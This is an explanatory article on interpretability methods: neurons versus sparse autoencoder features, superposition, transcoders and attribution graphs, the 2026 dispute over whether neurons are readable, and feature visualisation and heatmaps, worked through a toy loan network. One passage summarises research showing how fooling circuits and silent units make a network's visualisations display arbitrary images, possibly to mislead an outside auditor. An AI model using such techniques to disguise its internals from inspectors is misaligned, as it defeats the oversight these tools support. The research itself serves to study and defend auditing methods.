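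Maintenance matters because each package depends on a framework that keeps changing. LXT's documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, describes the project as under active development. SHAP was still in research use in October 2026, when *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* ran SHAP's exact version for linear models on 32,768 features and its DeepLIFT-based version on a small network. Continued use is weaker evidence of maintenance than a recent release, so anyone choosing Zennit, Captum or iNNvestigate would benefit from checking the release history against their own version of PyTorch or TensorFlow. Licensing also matters to businesses. LXT has an open-source licence, but its documentation warns that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

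## Decomposing the network into parts

An attribution explains one applicant's score, so each new applicant needs a new attribution. The network itself has to be split only once, but the same parts must account for every applicant's score. The loan network splits easily into its two hidden units, whose weighted sum gives the right score for all eight applicants.

This split also shows how the default affects the output for applicant (1,1,1), without requiring a choice of attribution method or baseline. The default switches off the second unit, which would otherwise have added a point. Attribution methods gave the default a contribution of 0, −0.5 or −1, depending on the method and the baseline. In larger networks, finding the parts is the hard step.

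### What counts as a part

Neurons are the obvious parts to divide a network into. In a transformer, most of the neurons people study are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which alternate with the attention layers. An MLP block computes the activations of thousands of neurons from a list of numbers, then converts these activations into another list. The network adds that list to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer.

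There is a mathematical reason to prefer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a "privileged basis". For example, applying ReLU to the total and the difference of the loan network's two sums, instead of to the sums themselves, would produce a different network.

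A part could also be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. The loan network's two activations give a point in a plane, and the score rises as that point moves in the direction (2, 1). This direction represents the score, though neither unit does alone. Directions matter most in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status.

Another option is to split the network's fixed weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, instead of splitting the activations that a particular input produces.

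In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how widely a network spreads a feature by training simple classifiers to detect it from only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, it is a reasonable part to use for that feature, but if the classifier needs many, a direction may be a better choice.

### Superposition

Early results favoured treating neurons as the parts of a network. *Zoom In* (2020) describes an image classifier in which neurons for wheels and windows feed a neuron for cars. But another neuron in the same classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic, and they looked even more common in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language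 model. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than its activation space has dimensions.

Two activations can represent three features if the features' directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, add the products, and replace a negative result with zero. With only the first feature present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. With the first two present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel out and every reading is zero.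 The scheme works as long as few features are present at once.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, it could store two features in two neurons along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons, its neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers have to recover the directions in activation space that correspond to features. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped bring the method to language models.

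Given activations x, the encoder computes a list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training adjusts both to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, normally with length 1.

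In the example with three directions, suppose only the second feature is present. An SAE that has found this feature's direction needs one entry of 1, with a penalty of λ, while one that used the plane's axes would need entries of 0.5 and 0.87, with a penalty of 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the true directions. The penalty also shrinks the entries. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct entry is 0.95 instead of 1. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

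The reconstruction objective has limits that more data can't remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

The sparsest description may also differ from the one the network uses. The ideal applicant (1,1,0) activates both hidden units of the loan network, so an SAE with one feature per unit incurs a penalty of 2λ. Adding a third feature in the diagonal direction lets the SAE describe this applicant with a single entry of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The feature for the first unit then stays at zero, even though the unit is active. Researchers have found something similar in language models, which they call absorption. A feature for words beginning with L can fail to respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

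### Tracing one output through the parts

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network but not how the network computes them. A transcoder also has a large, sparse hidden layer, but it learns to predict the output of an MLP block from the block's input, so it can replace the block's calculation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders' features are also more interpretable than those of SAEs.

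In 2025 Anthropic built attribution graphs using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to every later layer. The researchers replaced the MLP blocks with the transcoder, ran a prompt, and held the attention weights and normalising factors fixed at their values for that prompt. With these fixed, the influence of one active feature on another is the product of the first feature's activation and the weights connecting them, and the influences on each feature add up. The graph shows these contributions as arrows from the input tokens through the features to the output, with error nodes for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. In the best-known example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin".

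The loan network's graph for (1,1,1) is small. Arrows run from income, savings and the bias to the first unit, and from there to the score. The second unit is inactive, so neither it nor the default has an arrow, the same gap LRP had.

Arora and colleagues asked whether such tracing needs a transcoder or an SAE at all. They used a grammar test in which the language model Llama 3.1 8B continues phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is right and "has" is wrong. They ranked the model's neurons by attribution, kept the top ones, and set everything else to its average activation. Faithfulness was the share of the model's preference for the right verb that survived:

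faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the output for the right verb minus the output for the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every part has its average activation. For each of four sentence types, the researchers selected neurons on 300 pairs of phrases and tested them on 40 others. They also checked that the preference for the right verb disappeared without the chosen neurons.

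About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, making the neuron circuits as sparse as circuits built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the outputs of MLP blocks, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a relative of LRP that needs one backward pass instead of ten. Arora and colleagues also traced a city-to-state-to-capital question through small groups of neurons, with results much like Anthropic's, and changed the model's answers by altering those neurons. The 200-neuron figure is for choosing between two forms of a verb, though, which is a very simple behaviour, so we can't use it to estimate how many neurons a long argument would need.

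### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts. Researchers at Apollo Research introduced it in early 2025. Their method searches for parts that add up to the original weights, are simple, and are mostly unnecessary on any given input. A later version uses parts of rank one, in which every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. It tests the parts by randomly switching off those marked unnecessary and checking that the output hardly changes.

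The loan network's hidden layer has the weights (1, 1, 0) for the first unit and (1, 0, −2) for the second. Splitting them by unit gives one piece for each row, while splitting them by input gives one piece each for income, savings and the default. Both sets of pieces add up to the same weights. For the applicant (1,1,1), the split by unit needs only the first piece, since removing the second raises that unit's sum from −1 to 0 and leaves its activation at 0. The split by input needs all three, because the score becomes 3 without the default piece and 0 without either of the others. Requiring few pieces per applicant therefore favours the split by unit, at least for this one.

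Rank-one pieces are often too small to be whole mechanisms, so a further step groups them. Mayner compared ways of grouping them in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. Grouping pieces that mattered on the same inputs worked better than using a measure based on output gradients, which Mayner had predicted would work best. The language model in this comparison had 67 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so researchers have yet to show that parameter decomposition can explain the networks people use.

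### Software

TransformerLens is a Python library that lets researchers read or overwrite almost any activation in an open language model. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, used the library to intervene on single neurons in Gemma-2-2B without training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAELens trains and loads SAEs, and circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs from transcoders.

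The website Neuronpedia lets visitors search features by their descriptions, steer a model by changing its features, and build graphs with the site's version of Circuit Tracer, all without programming. Its collections include Qwen-Scope, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026. Qwen-Scope has about 64,000 features for a single layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Language models write most feature descriptions because there are too many features for people to label by hand.

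### Whether learned features belong to the network

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature a model uses, which might let them verify that the model never lies. This check would work only if the list were complete and different SAEs found roughly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs learn the same features when trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the random starting weights changed. They paired the features of two SAEs so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if it matched in both the encoder and the decoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs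 with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for definite articles and other words common in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The closest match in another SAE had a vague description involving punctuation, which scored 0.46. So a single SAE can miss features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't be taken for a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

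SAEs disagreed less when they were trained for longer or used the older ReLU design with its sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of that older kind, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Others have tried to make SAEs more stable, including Fel and colleagues with their "archetypal" SAE for vision models in 2025. But more data doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE can work well without having reproducible features.

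SAEs may also find plausible features that training did not put there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, then tried to identify where they were active using only the descriptions. Its scores on this task were often similar for trained and random networks, particularly for the largest model. The scores fell almost to chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random representation.

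This result casts more doubt on the scores than on SAEs. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure already present in language, in which case an SAE could be describing it correctly. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, whereas in random networks features mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They want interpretability researchers to test each explanation statistically against explicit alternatives, such as a random network.

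SAEs also disappointed in practical use. In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features as inputs to small classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority that year after simple classifiers on the raw activations did better at detecting harmful requests. Peng, Movva and colleagues replied with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Their advice seems reasonable, because someone who already has labelled examples of harmful requests can train a classifier on them, while an SAE can find a concept nobody thought to label.

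### The 2026 dispute over neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, challenged the reason for using SAEs. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons and that researchers can mostly read a network's own neurons directly. He had helped write *Zoom In*, so he was partly arguing against his own earlier work.

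Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. When he and his colleagues first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the cause, those neurons should have combined unrelated things.

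*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports an earlier example of the effect of architecture. Changing the nonlinear function in language models raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35% to 60%. But the change may also have hidden other features, so the readable neurons may not capture everything the network represents.

Cammarata gives rough figures from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

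These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related text recursive generalisation and considers it orderly, but someone who saw only the final neuron might well call it polysemantic. He acknowledges that the figures change with the definition and with how many weak activations are included, and he describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

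*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises objections to the essay that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems just as hard. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

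Potts's objection became weaker in November, when Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

The first test was ablation, or switching parts off. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token raised the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single role or one role far more important than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

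The last tests checked whether descriptions written by AI agents could predict what neurons do. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and could estimate the neuron's activation on each token. For strong activations, substituting these estimates for a switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the damage that Tigges and colleagues considered repairable. Texts written with the help of the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real. But random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron, and the 73% leaves out weak activations.

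The ablation result also looks less general than it first did. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person couldn't follow that many neurons for every token, even if each had a perfect one-line description.

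Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually favourable for decomposition. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP blocks, and that the difference grows when the router uses fewer experts. inneratom-ai found in two other models that much of this selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens, but hadn't yet checked the model that Goodfire used.

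The choice of test texts is another open question. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most useful for predicting a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary text might fail in the unfamiliar situations where safety researchers need it.

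Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

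Combinations of neurons therefore still matter, as Cammarata had allowed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found small sets of neurons that do arithmetic together, some by detecting the range a number falls in. Describing each neuron alone would not show how such a set arrives at an answer.

Neurons have a practical advantage over SAE features because nobody has to train a second network to find them, and researchers who study the same model start with the same parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen from their descriptions and effects steered models about as well as trained methods did and usually detected harmful text better than keyword search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples still detected it better in most cases,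 a limit that neurons share with SAE features.

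## Visualising what a network responds to

Before describing a neuron in words, researchers need to find out what activates it, and they often do this visually. A method counts as a visualisation if it is used to let a person see something, whatever calculation it involves. For example, attribution scores become a visualisation when someone uses them to colour a photo.

A visualisation can be an input built to strongly activate a unit, a map laid over a real input, or a plot of how the network represents many inputs.

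### Building an input that excites a unit

Activation maximisation searches for the input x that makes a chosen activation a(x) as large as possible:

x* = argmax a(x)

The search usually works by gradient ascent, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes. A program starts from some input, computes the slope of the activation for every input value, and moves each value a little way uphill:

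x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The step size η controls how far the input values move in each update. The program repeats the update until it reaches a stopping point, such as a maximum number of steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Suppose the loan network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and the search starts at (0.6, 0.6, 0.2). Both hidden units are active there, the score is 0.6, and its slopes are 3 for income, 2 for savings and −2 for the default. With η = 0.1, the first step leads to (0.9, 0.8, 0), which scores 2.3. The second step would go outside the allowed range, so the program limits the values to between 0 and 1. This gives (1, 1, 0), the ideal applicant, with the highest possible score of 3.

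The search doesn't always find the highest-scoring input. If it starts at (0.6, 0.6, 0.8), the large default keeps the second unit inactive, so the slope for the default is 0. Income and savings rise to 1, the default stays at 0.8, and the search stops with a score of 2. Someone looking only at this result might think that defaults raise the score.

Maximising the first hidden unit alone causes a different problem. Its activation is ReLU(I + S − 1), which doesn't depend on the default. The search sets income and savings to 1 and leaves the default wherever it started. All of these results are correct, since (1, 1, 0.2) and (1, 1, 0.8) activate the unit equally, but a viewer can't tell from either one that the unit ignores the default.

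### What the regulariser contributes

A photo has many thousands of input values, and a unit may leave most of them undetermined. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains that a search starting from random noise often produces images that look nothing like real ones, because extreme pixels and fine repetitive patterns can also cause high activations. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), the regulariser, for unnatural images:

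x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

One simple regulariser is the squared length ‖x‖², which favours values near zero. According to Montavon and colleagues, it produces mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour in important places. Another is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

The first hidden unit in the loan network ignores defaults, so maximising its activation alone doesn't determine the value of the default input. With a small penalty on ‖x‖², the best input is (1,1,0), whatever the starting point. This represents an applicant without a default, but only because of the penalty. If the penalty's strength, λ, is above 0.5, the best input is (0,0,0), which doesn't activate the unit at all.

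A regulariser can also be learned from data. Montavon and colleagues describe maximising log p(class | x) + log p(x), where the second term comes from a separate model of which inputs are common. If almost everyone in the lender's records with an income and savings had a past default, this term could add a past default to the resulting input. Another version searches over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels, so every candidate looks fairly realistic.

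Using a data model or generator makes the pictures look better, but it also makes it harder to tell what came from the network. Montavon and colleagues warn that a data model fitted too closely could hide a classifier's failures. They made pictures of handwritten digits in three ways, and the classifier recognised all of them with full certainty. Only the pictures made with a data model or generator were sharp and realistic, so a picture's realism is a poor guide to how strongly the network responds to it.

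The most widely tested method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, describes the image as a sum of waves, strengthens the broad waves relative to the fine ones, and randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image during the search. These random changes make the search unlikely to settle on a pattern that excites the unit only at one exact position. The method does not use a learned model of the data.

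### Testing the pictures on people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether pictures made with the 2017 method help people predict what a network does. They used InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which applies the same unit at every position in an image to produce a grid of activations called a feature map. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least, then had to pick which of two new photos also activated it strongly.

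In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with real photos. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photos. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photos, and experts and lay people did not differ significantly.

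The photos may have had an advantage, since the new images were also photos. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable for this use, but supporters of synthetic pictures also claim that such pictures isolate what makes a unit respond. A collection of photos can't easily show whether a unit detects dogs' eyes or dogs' faces if the two nearly always appear together.

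Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Participants saw two copies of a photo that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different area, and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. A person who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell which patch hides it.

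The crowdworkers scored about 67% with synthetic pictures and between 66% and 67% with photos, mixtures of both, or photos blurred everywhere except the important area. They scored 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy whose patch covered the lower-contrast area would have scored 63%. The two researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. So synthetic pictures helped a little, but gave no special advantage in identifying causes.

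In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine vision models using a much larger version of Borowski and colleagues' task, with 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. People chose correctly about 80% of the time with photos as references, and photos helped more than synthetic pictures in every model tested with both. Newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Training a model to resist adversarial changes, small alterations meant to fool it, made its synthetic pictures more helpful, though still less helpful than photos.

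They also made the task harder for two of the models by having participants compare photos with slightly less extreme activations, rather than the very highest and lowest. Scores with photo references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. Participants had learned what the images that activate a unit most look like, but not much about how the unit responds to other images. Similarly, the loan network's ideal applicant, (1,1,0), doesn't show that the network also approves (1,1,1).

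These scores depend on the unit and the viewer as well as the picture. Cammarata argues that weak tools helped make the late layers of InceptionV1 seem incoherent, which suggests that better pictures could raise scores on the same units. Photos are a good control because people could predict many units' responses better from them than from the synthetic pictures.

### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

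Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything. Their fooling circuit exploits the difference between photos and the strange images that appear during the search for a visualisation.

Suppose a unit in the last layer responds to feathers, and someone wants activation maximisation to produce a picture of a donut for it. They train a small classifier to detect whether the input is a photo or an image generated during the activation maximisation search. The classifier lets the feather signal through and blocks the signal from a donut unit when the input is a photo, and does the opposite when it is a search image. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photos, but activation maximisation produces a donut.

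Geirhos and colleagues built this circuit for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and rearranged all of the units' pictures. In another version, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, so the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier. It adds silent units, which never activate for the training photos but respond to the much higher activations that occur during a search. A similar trick works on the loan network if the search can raise inputs above 1. Adding 10·ReLU(D − 1) to the score changes nothing for the eight applicants, because their D is never above 1. But a search starting from (1, 1, 1.2) would increase D without limit, and the result would suggest that defaults raise the score. Geirhos and colleagues used silent units to make the pictures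 for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 look almost identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

A company could use such tricks to mislead an outside auditor, although Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will become realistic. They were more interested in whether ordinary networks also process search images differently from photos. If a picture explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units across the layers as photos of cats do.

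They checked this in an unmodified InceptionV1, using pictures made with the 2017 method for units in the last layer. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a picture made for one class were about as different from those for photos of that class as the activations for photos of unrelated classes were. Similarity increased only in the last third. The mismatch therefore extended into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. Some difference in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, since a picture of a cat needn't have the same fine texture as a photo.

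There is also a mathematical limit. Suppose we know the inputs where a function f is highest and lowest, and its values there, and we use any fixed rule to predict its value elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, some function f′ has the same highest and lowest points but gives

largest error ≥ (f′ₘₐₓ − f′ₘᵢₙ) / 2

Always guessing halfway between the two values does just as well. In the loan network, the highest score is 3, at (1,1,0), and the lowest is 0, at (0,0,0) and some other points. A network that computes 3·ReLU(I + S − D − 1) gives the same scores at these two points. But it scores (1,1,1) as 0 and refuses the loan, whereas the original scores it as 2 and approves the loan.

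The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that pictures are uninformative for trained networks. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment clearly learned something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods, such as real examples. They note that someone can manipulate the selection of real examples too.

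### Making the pictures more natural

Many later methods try to keep the search closer to real images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the 2017 method puts far too much fine detail into pictures for modern networks. Their method, MACO, also describes an image as a sum of waves, each of which has a magnitude r and a phase φ, roughly its strength and position:

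x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average for real photos and searches only over the phases, which people mostly rely on to recognise objects. It therefore needs no regulariser, and the only random changes it needs are cropping and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with a task like the covered-patch experiment, using three networks. Participants did significantly better with MACO than with the 2017 method, which was not significantly better than having no pictures. Making the pictures look natural lowers the target activation. In one vision transformer, removing the random changes and the mask that hides unimportant areas more than doubled the activation but made the pictures less similar to real photos. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may need to look unnatural to reveal something odd that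 the network has learned.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image that matches the activation distributions of real images. It collects real images relevant to a unit and records how their activations are distributed in earlier layers. It ignores where the activations occur, so the result isn't a copy of one of those images. For hidden units, it also weights activations by their LRP relevance, so that background grass in many bird photos, for example, doesn't appear in the visualisation of a beak detector.

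This produces pictures that other networks recognise too. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the right class for 66.6% of the pictures VITAL made for a ResNet-50's classes, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photos. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately.

VITAL acts directly on the earlier layers, where Geirhos and colleagues found a mismatch. But it takes its targets from real photos, so its pictures' resemblance to photos is less surprising. The main human study compared VITAL with other synthetic methods but not with the photos, which had outperformed synthetic pictures in the earlier experiments. It has not yet been shown that viewers learn more from a VITAL picture than from the photos used to make it.

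Language models need a different approach because words can't change gradually as pixels can. Goodfire's researchers, for example, composed texts from neuron descriptions instead.

### Heatmaps over a real input

A heatmap shows which parts of one real input mattered for an output. Many papers call it a saliency map or an attribution map, and Akhtar (2023) points out in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* that these are technically synonyms. Any attribution method, including LRP, can supply the colours.

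Sensitivity heatmaps are the simplest kind. Montavon and colleagues give each input the square of its slope:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

For the loan applicant (1,1,1), the slopes are (2, 2, 0), and squaring them gives the map's values, (4, 4, 0). For the ideal applicant (1,1,0), the slopes are (3, 2, −2) and the values are (9, 4, 4). The ideal applicant has no default, but the second map highlights that feature because acquiring a default would lower the score. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so the default gets the same colour as savings. Montavon and colleagues say such a map explains what would make an image more or less like a car, rather than what makes it a car.

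The colour scale can also mislead, because software often rescales each map so that its highest value has the brightest colour. Income would then look equally bright for both applicants, even though its value is 4 in one map and 9 in the other.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on a layer's feature maps instead of on single pixels. It suits convolutional networks, so it can't be applied to the loan network. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, with activation Aᵏᵢⱼ at row i and column j, and yᶜ for the score of class c before any conversion to a probability. Grad-CAM first averages the slopes over all Z positions to get a weight for each feature map:

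αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with four positions each. One has an activation of 2 in the top left corner and a weight of 1. The other has an activation of 3 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −0.5. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −1.5 in the bottom right. ReLU keeps the 2 and turns the −1.5 into 0, so the heatmap shows only the evidence for the class.

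Finally, the program stretches L to the size of the photo. In a ResNet-50, the last feature maps have only 7 × 7 positions, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels in a photo 224 pixels wide. The smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture come from this stretching. Akhtar says the stretching gives such maps poor resolution, and mentions a method called CAMERAS that combines several image sizes to produce sharper maps.

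Even a sharp heatmap shows only where in an image the network is responding. If the bright area covers a dog's head, the network may be responding to the ears, the colour of the fur or the outline. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that heatmaps helped users find biases in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones. Fel suggests this may be because the networks reason too differently from people, or because heatmaps leave out too much by not showing what the network perceives.

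### What an attention map shows

An attention map displays the weights of one attention layer in a transformer, usually as a grid or as lines between words. The layer uses them to mix a list of numbers vⱼ from each token j into a new list for token i:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

An attention map correctly shows the weights aᵢⱼ, the proportions in which the layer mixes the tokens' value vectors. It doesn't show the vectors, and a token with a large weight may contribute very little if its values are small. For example, token A, with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, adds 0.09, while token B, with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, adds 0.5. The map makes A look nine times as important, although B contributes more than five times as much.

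The labels can also be misleading, because by the later layers the list at the position of "bank" may contain information from many other words. A strong line to "bank" therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is using that word. A layer usually has many sets of attention weights, called heads, and a map of one head leaves out the others, the MLP blocks, and the path around the layer through the residual stream.

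An attention map also does not depend on which output we want to explain. If an image transformer is given a photo of a cat and a dog, its attention weights are the same whether we want to explain the score for "cat" or the score for "dog". The map accurately shows one step in the calculation, but it is not an attribution. To find out how much a part of the input affected the output, we have to follow the calculation through to the output or change that part and run the model again.

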